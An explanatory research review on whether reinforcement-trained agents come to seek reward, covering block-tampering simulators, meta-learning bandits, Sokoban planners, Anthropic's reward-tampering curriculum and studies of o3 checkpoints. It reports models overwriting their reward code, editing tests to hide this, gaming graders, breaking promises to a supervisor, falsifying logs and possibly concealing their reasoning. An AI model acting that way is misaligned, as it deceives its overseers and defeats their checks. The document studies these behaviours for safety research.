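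The danger is much smaller in training, though. If a coding agent deletes everything in its container, the trainer restores the container for the next episode. The agent also can't veto an experiment for being stupid, because the trainer samples actions from the policy, and any action with a positive probability can come up. The objection therefore works better against exhaustive exploration of the real world than against discovering a particular form of tampering that is easy to find in a simulator.

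### Agents that could move their own reward

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind built a 3D simulator in which an agent could easily tamper with its own reward. They removed the usual secure reward channel and stored the reward in the positions of two blocks, which the agent could push, carry or throw like any other object. The learning algorithm received the distance between the blocks as the reward. The agent's task was to collect apples, worth 1 point each, and then open a door to a large apple worth 10.

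Uesato and colleagues trained several agents in this world. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary training, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
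| Policy gradient on approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the second row ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off. The detector had caught an earlier agent in 98% of episodes. But the agent that trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The 6% in the first row presumably comes from accidental knocks, since that agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks.

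The last two agents learned from approval, a score for how good an action is given its long-term consequences. They maximized only the next score, so they had no reason to travel to a block in order to tamper later. But the agents that learned from approval of their own actions still grabbed a block when their route to an apple took them past one.

Decoupled approval removes this incentive by drawing two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one, the supervisor scores the other, and only the scored action receives an update. Suppose the action that the agent carries out, $a$, adds an offset $c$ to the score of the other action, $k$. Because the two draws are independent, the offset's average contribution to the update is

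$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k|s)\big]=\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k|s)\big]=0.$$

Subtracting a fixed baseline from every return makes no difference on average for the same reason. The result holds only if tampering shifts the scores of all possible queries equally. The supervisor must also be able to judge consequences in advance. In the experiments, those judgments came from a network trained on the secure version of the task.

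Uesato and colleagues separate two incentives that arguments about convergence often conflate. A convergence incentive concerns the policy that unlimited training would reach, while an update incentive concerns the direction of the next update. Real training always stops short of that limit, so the update incentive often matters more. A learner can have a convergence incentive to tamper, but no update will push it toward tampering until tampering occurs in its experience.

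Training in the simulator found tampering quickly because the blocks were in the same room as the apples. The agent in the second row took reward without doing the task, which is the behaviour Turner's test is meant to detect, though it did so on only one task. It was also a value-based agent, so its 78% isn't direct evidence about policy gradients. And it may have learned only that carrying blocks brings reward, with no concept of a reward process. The experiments show that ordinary training finds tampering when tampering is easy and brings high reward, but they don't show what the agent was trying to achieve.

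### How far frontier training explores

Trainers of language models don't usually add random actions. The model explores by sampling from its own probabilities, which come from pretraining. Suppose a command that overwrites a test file is ten tokens long. A policy that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write it once in $10^{50}$ attempts. A language model that gives each successive token a probability of 40% would write it about once in 10,000. Pretraining, which involves no reward, can therefore turn an impractical search into the case in the third row of the button table.

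Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning takes a model much beyond what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. With enough attempts, even a solution the base model rarely produces will appear. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly made existing solutions more frequent, while narrowing the range of problems a model could solve at all.

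Two replies from the same year dispute this. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and report gains on problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues objected to the measure, because a base model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained model kept its lead. Both replies are compatible with the view that short training mainly amplifies what the base model can already do. The 2026 experiment with the key and the hammer supports that view, since agents that rarely switched to the hammer never learned to.

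Even if training could only amplify what a base model sometimes does, it could still amplify tampering, provided the base model sometimes tampers. Training also uses many attempts, so it can include rare behavior. An update based on 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems (illustrative figures, since the laboratories don't publish theirs) would contain, on average, one or two examples of anything that happens once in 10,000 attempts.

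How strongly training reinforces such an example depends on the problem. Under GRPO, if all 16 attempts pass, including one that overwrote the tests, the multiplier is zero and the tampering is not reinforced. If the other 15 fail, the tampering attempt's multiplier is 3.9. A rare attempt at tampering is therefore most likely to become a habit when it occurs on a problem too hard for the model to solve honestly.

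Many training recipes also penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, which changes what full convergence would produce. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Suppose that on some problem tampering earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the starting policy tampers once in 10,000 attempts. The best policy then tampers 69% of the time at $\beta=0.1$, but only 1.5% at $\beta=0.2$. A strong enough penalty can therefore keep a rare behaviour rare however long training lasts, though some published recipes for reasoning models leave the penalty out.

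Chance also affects the outcome. When Geodesic ran its toy model with each update estimated from a few samples instead of computed exactly, runs from the same starting point ended with different behaviours, depending on the first few updates. Over the same number of steps, some starting points that led to honest work under exact updates occasionally led to cheating under sampled ones. Larger batches and smaller steps made the outcomes vary less. The group cautions that a toy model doesn't prove that language models behave this way, and suggests investigating whether developers could check the first steps of each run and discard runs that start badly.

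## Can a policy trained without planning learn to optimize reward?

Exploration limits which actions training can reinforce, but training can also reinforce a way of choosing actions. Gwern Branwen thinks this undermines Turner's claim even for the model-free policy gradient methods to which Turner restricted it. Through what researchers call meta-learning, PPO or REINFORCE may train a network that runs its own learning procedure, finding out during an episode which actions earn reward and then taking them. PPO and REINFORCE have no model of the environment, but if a network that models its environment earns more reward than one with fixed habits, their updates will favour it.

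Branwen compares training to evolution, which can't plan but produced people who plan how to win at Go. So even if a training algorithm doesn't plan, the system it trains might. The analogy is less helpful for predicting what the system will aim at, since evolution didn't select people for winning at Go.

### Two networks after a swap

Branwen illustrates the argument with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms that pay out at different rates. Suppose the left arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the right arm pays 1 with probability 0.2. A network without memory or inputs can only learn how often to choose left, and REINFORCE might raise that to 99%. If someone then stops the training and swaps the arms' payout probabilities, the network keeps choosing left 99% of the time and earns about 0.2 per pull. If training resumes, the network recovers slowly because it rarely tries the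 right arm. With a step size of 0.5, it needs several hundred pulls to return to choosing each arm half the time.

A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next. If its inputs include its last action and the reward that followed, and it trains on many episodes of a bandit task in which the arms' rewards sometimes swap, it can then switch arms after a few failures even with its weights frozen.

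How many failures should it take? Suppose the network has been choosing the better arm, and there is a 2% chance that a swap has just happened. A pull fails with probability 0.8 if the arms have swapped and 0.2 if they haven't, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After $n$ failures in a row, ignoring further swaps, the odds are

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{n}=\frac{4^n}{49}.$$

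| Failures in a row | Probability of a swap | Expected reward from staying | Expected reward from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The other arm has the higher expected reward only after the third failure. Trying it sooner would give the network no extra information, because with these payoffs a pull of either arm is equally informative.

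Branwen concludes that REINFORCE has trained an algorithm for which reward *is* the optimization target. But a much simpler program would make the same choices. A success divides the odds by four, so the program only has to subtract successes from failures and change arms when the difference reaches three. Branwen suggests a similar one-line rule as a replacement that needs less compute than the network once training has solved the problem. Such a rule responds to reward but doesn't predict it, so it is not an explicit reward maximizer. Watching a network change arms can't show whether it has learned a rule like this or learned to maximize reward explicitly.

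Turner's test is no help here either, because a bandit has no task apart from its reward.

### Learning with frozen weights

Two groups reported experiments of this kind in November 2016. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used an actor-critic method to train a recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandits with different payoffs, each lasting 100 pulls. They froze the weights and tested the network on new bandits. It lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, though more than the Gittins index, the best possible strategy for an agent that knows how likely each payoff is. These results average the best five of 100 runs with different settings. Without the reward input, the network did no better than chance.

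In another experiment, the payoffs changed during each episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. Only the rewards indicated which kind of episode the network was in. Its choices still fitted a higher learning rate when the payoffs changed quickly, and it beat a conventional learner whose learning rate was fixed at the value that worked best on average.

The clearest sign that the network learned more than a counting rule comes from a bandit with 11 arms and five pulls per episode. One arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the eleventh gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. Trying the first ten arms in turn until one gives 5, then repeating it, earns 11 on average. Starting with the eleventh arm earns about 0.55 on the first pull and 5 on each of the other four, for a total of 20.55. The network learned to start with the eleventh arm, giving up immediate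 reward to earn more later. However, the eleventh arm was the informative one in every episode, so the network could have learned to pull it as a fixed first move.

Wang and colleagues also used a test from neuroscience that distinguishes planning from habit. Each of two choices usually leads to its own place but sometimes to the other, and one place gives a reward much more often. If a choice leads to a reward by an unlikely route, a simple model-free learner repeats it. A planner switches, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the same place. The network switched, although they had trained it with a model-free algorithm. The researchers caution that this pattern has other explanations. For instance, a network could learn a fixed rule about what to choose after a reward in each place, without looking ahead.

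In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, to train a network to maximize total reward over several episodes of the same task. The network kept its internal state across those episodes, and they cleared it before drawing a new task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that such an objective favors early exploration because the information gained raises reward in later episodes.

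With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins approximation. Duan and colleagues closed this gap by training the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, so the network was capable of a better procedure than the one it had learned through reinforcement learning.

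In 2023, DeepMind applied the idea on a much larger scale with its Adaptive Agent, which could learn unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world about as quickly as people do.

### Reward has to be visible, and it has to vary

All these networks received their reward, or something that revealed it, as an input, and what earned reward changed from one episode or task to the next. If the left arm always gave more reward, a network would do best by always choosing left, even if it saw every reward, so training would not favor using that information. If the better arm changed but the network had no information about which one it was, it could only guess.

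Branwen points out that the clue could be something other than the reward. If an input indicated which arm was currently rewarded, the network would learn to follow that input and could switch arms without a single failure. He also speculates that a large enough network without memory could learn to switch if training continued through enough swaps of the rewarded arm, because the updates to its weights would serve as its memory.

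Even when both conditions hold, training may not produce a good learner. Wang and colleagues gave networks pairs of unfamiliar pictures, with the same picture in each pair always rewarded within an episode. The successful networks chose correctly from the second trial onward, but even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs produced such a network.

The networks also learned something less general than "maximize reward". Some were trained on bandits where the two payoff probabilities always added up to 1, and these networks did worse when the arms were independent. If one arm pays 30% of the time, a network that relies on this pattern may treat that as evidence that the other arm pays 70%, and switch to it even if it actually pays 10%.

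Throughout training, the reward that the network received as input was the same number that the trainer used to update its weights. Once the weights are frozen, only the input can influence the network. If one arm tampered with the input so that it always read 1, a network that had learned to repeat rewarded choices would probably keep choosing that arm after trying it. It would do so without any concept of tampering, because it would treat the arm like any other that produces reward.

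### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The bandit networks show that model-free training can produce a policy that responds to reward. Research on Sokoban shows that this training can also produce a planner. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that runs its layers three times before each move. It was trained with an actor-critic algorithm for 250 million steps, without being given a simulator or a search procedure, and then solved 97.3% of new levels. The researchers trained probes to read from its activations the direction from which the player would next enter each square of the board and the direction in which a box would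 next leave it.

Together, the answers formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the activations so that the network represented the player as never entering the short route and as starting along the long one. Edits to the final layer made the player take the long route and solve the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. Editing the planned route of a box worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes. The plans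 therefore guide the moves, at least in this game. The researchers also found signs of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of the network's internal values form maps of the board. In one map, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will move right. The network's weights extend a route by a few squares at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. If two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the network's memory of these maps at each step reduced the share of levels it solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other maps reduced it by 10.5%.

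### Boxes on targets, or reward?

In Bush and colleagues' version of the game, the network received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level, and −0.01 for each step. Its only input was the board, so it had no access to the reward, and the rule connecting the two never changed. This setup therefore lacked both of the conditions that made the bandit networks responsive to reward.

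The step penalty helps distinguish a plan for reward from a plan for getting boxes onto targets. For the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so a 12-step route earned 0.4 less than an 8-step one. A planner that added up predicted rewards would compare these totals, but the network's maps don't represent route length. The network usually takes the shorter route because its plans grow a little at a time and the shorter route connects first. The researchers used this knowledge to make it take the longer of two routes.

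Taufeeque and colleagues therefore call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. They conclude that its learned values differ from the training reward, although harmlessly. An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), cites the possibility of such a difference as a reason to look for learned planners.

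The network contains an estimate of its reward because actor-critic training requires one. But the estimate seems to depend on the plan, not the other way round. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes the estimate by counting the squares on its planned routes.

The maps do behave somewhat like action values, since targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones. Someone could therefore describe the network as pursuing an approximation of reward that leaves out the step cost. That description fits ordinary levels, but it would fail if engineers froze the weights and changed the rules to reward boxes in corners. The board would look the same, so the network would keep pushing boxes onto targets. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, would use new scoring rules as soon as its simulations reached the end of a game. Branwen is right that model-free training can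 produce a planner, but this planner's goal is a feature of the board that reliably led to reward.

### Showing a language model its scores

A language model can read its earlier attempts in its prompt, which gives it the kind of memory the recurrent network had. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a numerical score after each answer, then asked again with all earlier answers and scores in the prompt. The answers improved from round to round, even when the model had produced the scores itself. The researchers describe this as reinforcement learning that happens while the model is in use, without any change to its weights.

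But improvement alone doesn't show that the model used the scores, because it might have learned just as much from seeing its earlier answers. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the scores. On programming problems and simulated science tasks, some runs showed the model the true scores, some reversed them so that the best attempts looked worst, some showed random scores and some showed none. The model improved by nearly the same amount in every case. With reversed scores, it did slightly worse on the programming problems, but still far better than without any earlier attempts.

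They then tested six models on programming problems, this time giving each model the same earlier attempts under every scoring condition. Providing the attempts with their true scores improved results in 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem. The true scores beat both the random and the reversed scores in only 14 of those 147. That count probably understates the effect of the scores, because it excludes ties, and a model that solves a problem perfectly under every condition always ties.

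Kwon and colleagues did find an effect of scores with a more sensitive measurement, which calculated how much more likely one model was to repeat an earlier attempt when the prompt included it. True scores made the model slightly less likely to repeat its worst attempt and slightly more likely to repeat its best, as reinforcement learning would. But the largest effect of the scores was only about 14% of the effect of including the attempt in the prompt. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the share of new answers that copied it from 3% to 13%. Labelling every attempt a failure hardly reduced copying.

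Song and colleagues' results therefore aren't good evidence that ordinary language models try to increase a score given in the prompt. By contrast, the networks in the bandit experiments did no better than chance without their reward input, probably because they had trained on thousands of problems that they could solve only by using the reward. Kwon and colleagues tested no models trained to learn from scores in this way, and none known to have more than 100 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to models with that training or to the largest models.

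### Can a model see its reward in frontier training?

In the published methods for training reasoning models, the model never receives its score as input, and each attempt starts from a fresh prompt. But the prompt, or something that happens during the attempt, may still reveal what will score well. What is revealed depends on the training setup.

| Arrangement | What the model can read before it finishes | What it could learn to follow |
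|---|---|---|
| A mathematics problem, graded at the end | The problem | Correctness, as far as it can judge it |
| An essay, with the marking scheme in the prompt | The marking scheme | Whatever the scheme asks for |
| A programming task with tests it can run | The test results | Passing tests |
| Several attempts at one problem, with a score after each | The score | The score |

The last arrangement is closest to the 2016 experiments. A developer who wanted a model to improve over repeated attempts would have good reason to use it, and the training would directly reinforce the model for using the score. It isn't public whether any leading laboratory trains its strongest models this way.

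Coding agents trained without planning come close to optimizing reward. Suppose an agent has to write a function that rounds to the nearest whole number, but the instructions don't say how to round halves. The agent thinks it 90% likely that 2.5 should become 3. It runs the supplied tests, finds that they require 2, and changes the code. Its weights haven't changed, but it has used a signal correlated with reward to choose a better action, much as the recurrent network did after three failures. Because different tasks' tests require different things, training favours agents that pay attention to the results.

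Training clearly encourages a general ability to find out during a task what counts as success. This doesn't make the logged reward the agent's goal, since passing the tests still always produces a 1 in the log. A programmer who only wanted to help would also treat the tests as evidence of what the user meant.

Instructions work like the input that shows the bandit network which arm gives reward. They vary from prompt to prompt and usually predict what the grader will accept, so a model can earn high reward by following them. When a hidden grader rewards something other than following the instructions, the model can do better only by guessing how the grader works. If graders differ between environments in ways the model can recognize, learning to make such guesses can increase its reward during training.

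## Do language models trained by reinforcement act on beliefs about their grader?

A language model can predict what its grader rewards because its pretraining data includes text about graders, and acting on accurate predictions can raise its score. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research have tested models for this behaviour. An early experiment gave a model the chance to rewrite its own reward function. More recent experiments changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

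### Anthropic's tampering experiment

In 2024, Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to game easy tasks will go on to tamper with its reward. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* describes a curriculum in which each stage rewarded a bolder kind of gaming. The model first learned to agree with users' political views, and later to mark unfinished tasks on a checklist as complete. In the last environment, which the researchers used only for testing, the model could read and edit the code that calculated its reward.

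After the full curriculum, the model overwrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also edited the tests to hide what it had done. (Turner, citing the same experiment, gives 8 in about 33,000.) A model trained without the curriculum never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference isn't due to chance.

Both sides cite this result as support. Turner points to the low rate, while people who expect training to produce reward-seekers point to the rise from zero, because the model started tampering after learning milder tricks, even though nobody had rewarded it for tampering.

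A model whose goal is its reward number would show this behaviour far more often than 1 in 700 times. But training can amplify behaviour this rare, and Anthropic never trained the model in the last environment, so the experiment can't show how fast the rate would have grown.

### Talk about oversight during o3's training

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in 2025, sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of its alignment, and these remarks affected how often it misbehaved. In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced the origin of these remarks. They examined checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve capabilities and came before any safety training.

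During this stage, the share of answers on alignment tests in which the model showed awareness that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming, which also includes reasoning about other kinds of oversight, rose on both kinds of test. Reasoning about graders therefore carried over to tasks unlike those in training, as Meinke's model requires, but nobody measured whether it carried over better than ordinary skills did.

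In a test called Log Falsification, which puts an agent under pressure to falsify records, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the increase wasn't simply due to the model writing more. Incentives also mattered. In another test, the model was told before answering questions that its score could block its deployment. Its talk of evaluation increased over training when a score above some threshold would block deployment, but not when a score below the threshold would.

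Some of the model's comments about grading were blunt, such as one checkpoint's statement, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." Others were hard to spot because the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it. It also searched its environment for a grader more often.

The model didn't reliably behave worse as it reasoned more about oversight. In a test where it could lie to a safety board about its earlier survey answers, this reasoning increased, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Successful reward hacking in the training environments also stayed very low throughout, so it can't have been the main reason the reasoning spread. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that such reasoning, called metagaming, is broadly useful for earning reward. It may also have spread by accident, since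 training reinforces all the reasoning in a successful attempt, including the parts that didn't help.

OpenAI then gave o3 its safety training, with very different effects from one test to the next.

| Test | Metagaming at the end of capabilities training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
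| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in the second test and fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in the third. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the drop in the third test reflects a real change of motive or whether the model only learned to stop writing down the thoughts behind such actions. Training directly against the visible reasoning could make the problem worse by teaching the model to hide its reasoning.

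Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

### An even number, please

Alignment tests are complicated, and a model that discusses them at length may be confused about what anyone wants. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test on the same o3 checkpoints. The user asks for an even number, but a stray field in the prompt hints that an odd number earns the reward. The researchers measured how often the model followed the hint.

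The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, however the instructions were phrased. The model followed hints when the field was called "reward" and, increasingly over training, "score" or "grade", but ignored them when the field was called "cost" or "loss". This suggests it wasn't just acting on any odd detail in the prompt. The late checkpoint even followed a hint written in an almost unreadable programming language, which it had to decode by reasoning alone.

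Warnings reduced this behaviour but didn't end it. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint after the researchers told it that doing so would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to, even when the prompt made an audit almost certain. When the researchers promised in the prompt that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation, the model sometimes decided that they were bluffing.

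*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with odd and even swapped. The user asked for a random odd number, the stray field rewarded even numbers, and a checkpoint from late in training answered 4.

These results are hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the instructions, but the prompt looks like a puzzle, and a model trained to solve puzzles might reasonably suspect that the hidden hint is the real task. The hint also was not connected to any reward the model would receive, so the test shows only that the model acted on a sign of reward.

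### Why stated reasoning is a poor measure

Højmark and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on what a model writes about its motives, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or discuss the grader at length and then do something that doesn't follow from the discussion. On tests they designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints talked about satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%. Both rates are high, but neither differs enough between checkpoints to show a trend.

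The researchers also used short programming tasks to test whether the model would follow a grader's preference stated in the prompt. They told the model, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks around text in the code and that users preferred single ones, then swapped the two. Both checkpoints favored the grader's preferences, but the method couldn't establish which did so more. When the preferences were in the user's message, the late checkpoint had a larger gap between the grader and users than the early one (69 points to 56), but a slightly smaller gap between the grader and OpenAI's leadership (48 to 50). When the preferences were in other parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Of five further tests, two were higher for the early checkpoint, two were higher for the late one and one was a tie.

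A later model, GPT-5.5, was even less consistent. When the preferences were in the user's message, it favored the grader over the two opponents by 19 and 40 points. Adding one line that hinted at a hidden purpose made both gaps slightly negative. In some transcripts, it recognized the conflict as a test and deliberately chose against the grader.

The researchers reject this method partly because its results contradict their expectation that reward-seeking grows over training. That is a poor reason by itself, because it would favour whichever measure gives the expected answer. The better reason is that moving a sentence or adding a line can reverse the result. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its attitude to graders.

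### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Their preferred method, synthetic document finetuning, changes the model's belief before the test begins. It trains the model on invented news articles, memos, textbook chapters and other documents, all written as if some false claim were true. The model comes to treat the claim as background knowledge, so the test prompt contains nothing suspicious.

Højmark and colleagues chose three Python style choices that don't affect whether code is correct: single or double quotes, loops or list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list), and two ways of handling errors. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens. The documents describe what someone rewards or prefers, but never how an AI behaves, so a model trained on them can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

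Teaching a model one belief at a time didn't show whose preferences it was acting on, because the model could infer other people's preferences from that belief. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which a fictional European law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and started to write comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns its grader likes comprehensions might write them because it assumes users like them too.

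The solution is to teach the model about two parties who disagree. In one copy of the model, the grader $G$ prefers a style $f$ and some other party $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. In a second copy the preferences are the other way round. If $R$ is how often a copy's code has style $f$, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the other party would have a negative gap.

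Percentages are awkward when a style is already very common or very rare, because there is little room for the rate to move. The researchers therefore mostly report the gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta_f=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx1.39+0.85\approx2.2.$$

On this scale, a move from 90% to 98% counts as much as a move from 50% to about 84%.

We can model each party's preference as adding a pull to the log-odds, $g$ for the grader and $d$ for the other party, on top of the model's baseline $b$. The two copies then have log-odds of $b+g-d$ and $b-g+d$, and the gap between them is $2(g-d)$. Using two copies cancels out the baseline. But the gap is zero both when neither party's preference affects the model and when both affect it equally, so it measures only which party's preference has more influence.

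The method assumes that the model believes the documents. Højmark and colleagues scanned the reasoning in about 80,000 answers for doubts about the documents and found one answer in which a model wondered whether the information might be a red herring. A model could have doubts that it doesn't write down.

### The gap grows over o3's training

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They formed all six possible pairs from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. With three styles and two directions for each pair, this took 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint. They tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks and averaged the results.

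The late checkpoint sided with the grader over users, leadership and law more than the early one did. For each of the three, the estimated probability that the average gap with the grader grew rounds to 100%. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to authority. The same pattern could arise if users, leadership and law had all lost influence while the grader's stayed the same. But they probably had little influence to begin with, since the checkpoints hardly ever mentioned their preferences, even early on, in the four sets of tasks where the researchers checked.

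The increase was clearest on short programming tasks. The evidence was much weaker on exercises where the model works as an agent over several steps, with estimated probabilities of an increase between 60% and 81%. In one set of ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank, and the researchers don't know why.

One possible explanation is that the late checkpoint recalls the documents more readily. All four checkpoints remembered them about equally well when asked directly, but the late one mentioned them far more often during the coding tasks. On the ten sets of tasks added to the original four, it mentioned them in about 11% of its longest stretches of reasoning, compared with 1% for the early one. To control for this, Højmark and colleagues counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%, but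 the control is weaker than that probability suggests because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added sets. Also, if a model keeps thinking of its grader's preferences when nobody has mentioned a grader, that is arguably part of reward-seeking rather than a flaw in the measurement.

A more skilled programmer might also pay more attention to anything connected with code, and a code grader is more closely connected with code than a law is. The researchers suggest pitting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't yet done so.

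### Breaking a promise

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. They gave one copy of the model the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other copy, they swapped the grader's and the leadership's preferences.

They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only with a certain editing tool. To get access to the tool, the copy had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it.

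| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Swapping the beliefs about the grader and the leadership roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's by more than 60. In one of the late checkpoint's transcripts, the model wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, considered how the grader would mark the task, and concluded, "This is explicit deception".

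The 87% is close to the rate before the model had read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing didn't create the dishonesty. The opposite belief nearly removed it. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate, perhaps because all of them discuss honesty.

The result was similar in a version of Log Falsification, where the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. Each rate comes from a single finetuned copy and about 300 attempts. When the researchers trained a smaller model five times on overlapping samples of documents about list comprehensions, its rates stayed within 6 points of each other, so a gap of 78 points is unlikely to be noise.

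A model like the late checkpoint could therefore pass every test of honesty simply because it believes honesty is being graded.

These results come from a single training run, and none of the o3 checkpoints had received safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave. The released model followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint in the number test, so safety training had some effect. But in the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers noted that the released model still hacks rewards, and that some of its good behaviour depends on recognizing tests.

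### Checking the measure on known cases

A measure of motives is hard to validate, because nobody knows the true motives of an ordinary model. Højmark and colleagues therefore built three models whose motives were known. They started from gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, and trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the grader gap and its equivalents identified the right party every time. The method also mostly worked on the other three sets of tasks, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the extra training may not have fully overcome this.

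A harder test used two models that Redwood Research had trained for its own purposes. Redwood had rewarded gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for passing the tests on coding problems. Both learned to cheat by editing the test files. If this kind of cheating comes with a general interest in the grader, the trained models should have larger grader gaps than the originals.

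| Model | Average grader gap before | Average grader gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

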